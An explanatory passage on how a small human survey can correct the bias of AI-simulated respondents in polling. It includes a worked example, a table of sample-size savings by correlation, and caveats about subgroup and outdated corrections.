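Adding more simulated people to a poll does not make it accurate, because they repeat the same errors. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer from all their simulated people was about as accurate as the average from ten real people.

A small human survey can measure the error and correct for it. The corrected estimate is

human average + k × (average of all agents − average of the surveyed people's agents)

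where k says how far to trust the agents. Suppose a city has an agent for each of its 100,000 residents, and 70% of the agents put privacy before safety. It surveys 400 residents, of whom 52% put privacy first, while 68% of their own agents do. The agents therefore overstate support for privacy by about 16 points. With k = 1, the estimate is 52 + (70 − 68) = 54%. The human answers remove the agents' general bias, and the agents help only by showing how the 400 differ from the rest of the city.

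How many human answers this saves depends on how well the agents distinguish one person from another. If the city chooses k well and has many more agents than surveyed people, the number of people it must survey for a given precision falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between people's answers and their agents' answers.

| Correlation between people and agents | People needed for the precision of a survey of 400 |
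|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.20 (average in Peng and colleagues' studies) | 384 |
| 0.64 (Park and colleagues, questions with ordered answers) | 236 |

These savings are calculated, not measured. The last is probably too high, because it uses Park and colleagues' estimate of the correlation between underlying attitudes, which is usually higher than the correlation between the answers people tick. The savings also depend on k, which should be about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.20. Setting k to 1 instead would add so much noise that the city would need about 640 people, more than if it used no agents.

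A more ambitious approach is to train the model on human answers to the questions of interest. Park and colleagues did this with a smaller model and raised accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. But in each round, the model learned from about 840 people's answers to predict those of the other 210. The study doesn't show how few people would have been enough.

A correction for the whole population may be badly wrong for a group within it. In Pew's April survey, the simulation overstated approval of Trump by 12 points. Subtracting 12 points from each party's simulated figure would put approval at 76% among Republicans, still 7 points too high, and at minus 4% among Democrats. Each group needs its own human sample. Corrections also go out of date. The error was 9 points in January, so a pollster who reused that correction in April would have reported 37% approval when the real figure had fallen to 34%.

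Correcting the average doesn't reveal individual priorities. The city would know that about 54% of residents put privacy first, but not whether Ines does. It would have to ask her, and a question about privacy and safety takes much less of her time than an interview long enough to build her agent. Park and colleagues therefore recommend collecting such detailed material only when researchers expect to use the simulation for many different purposes.
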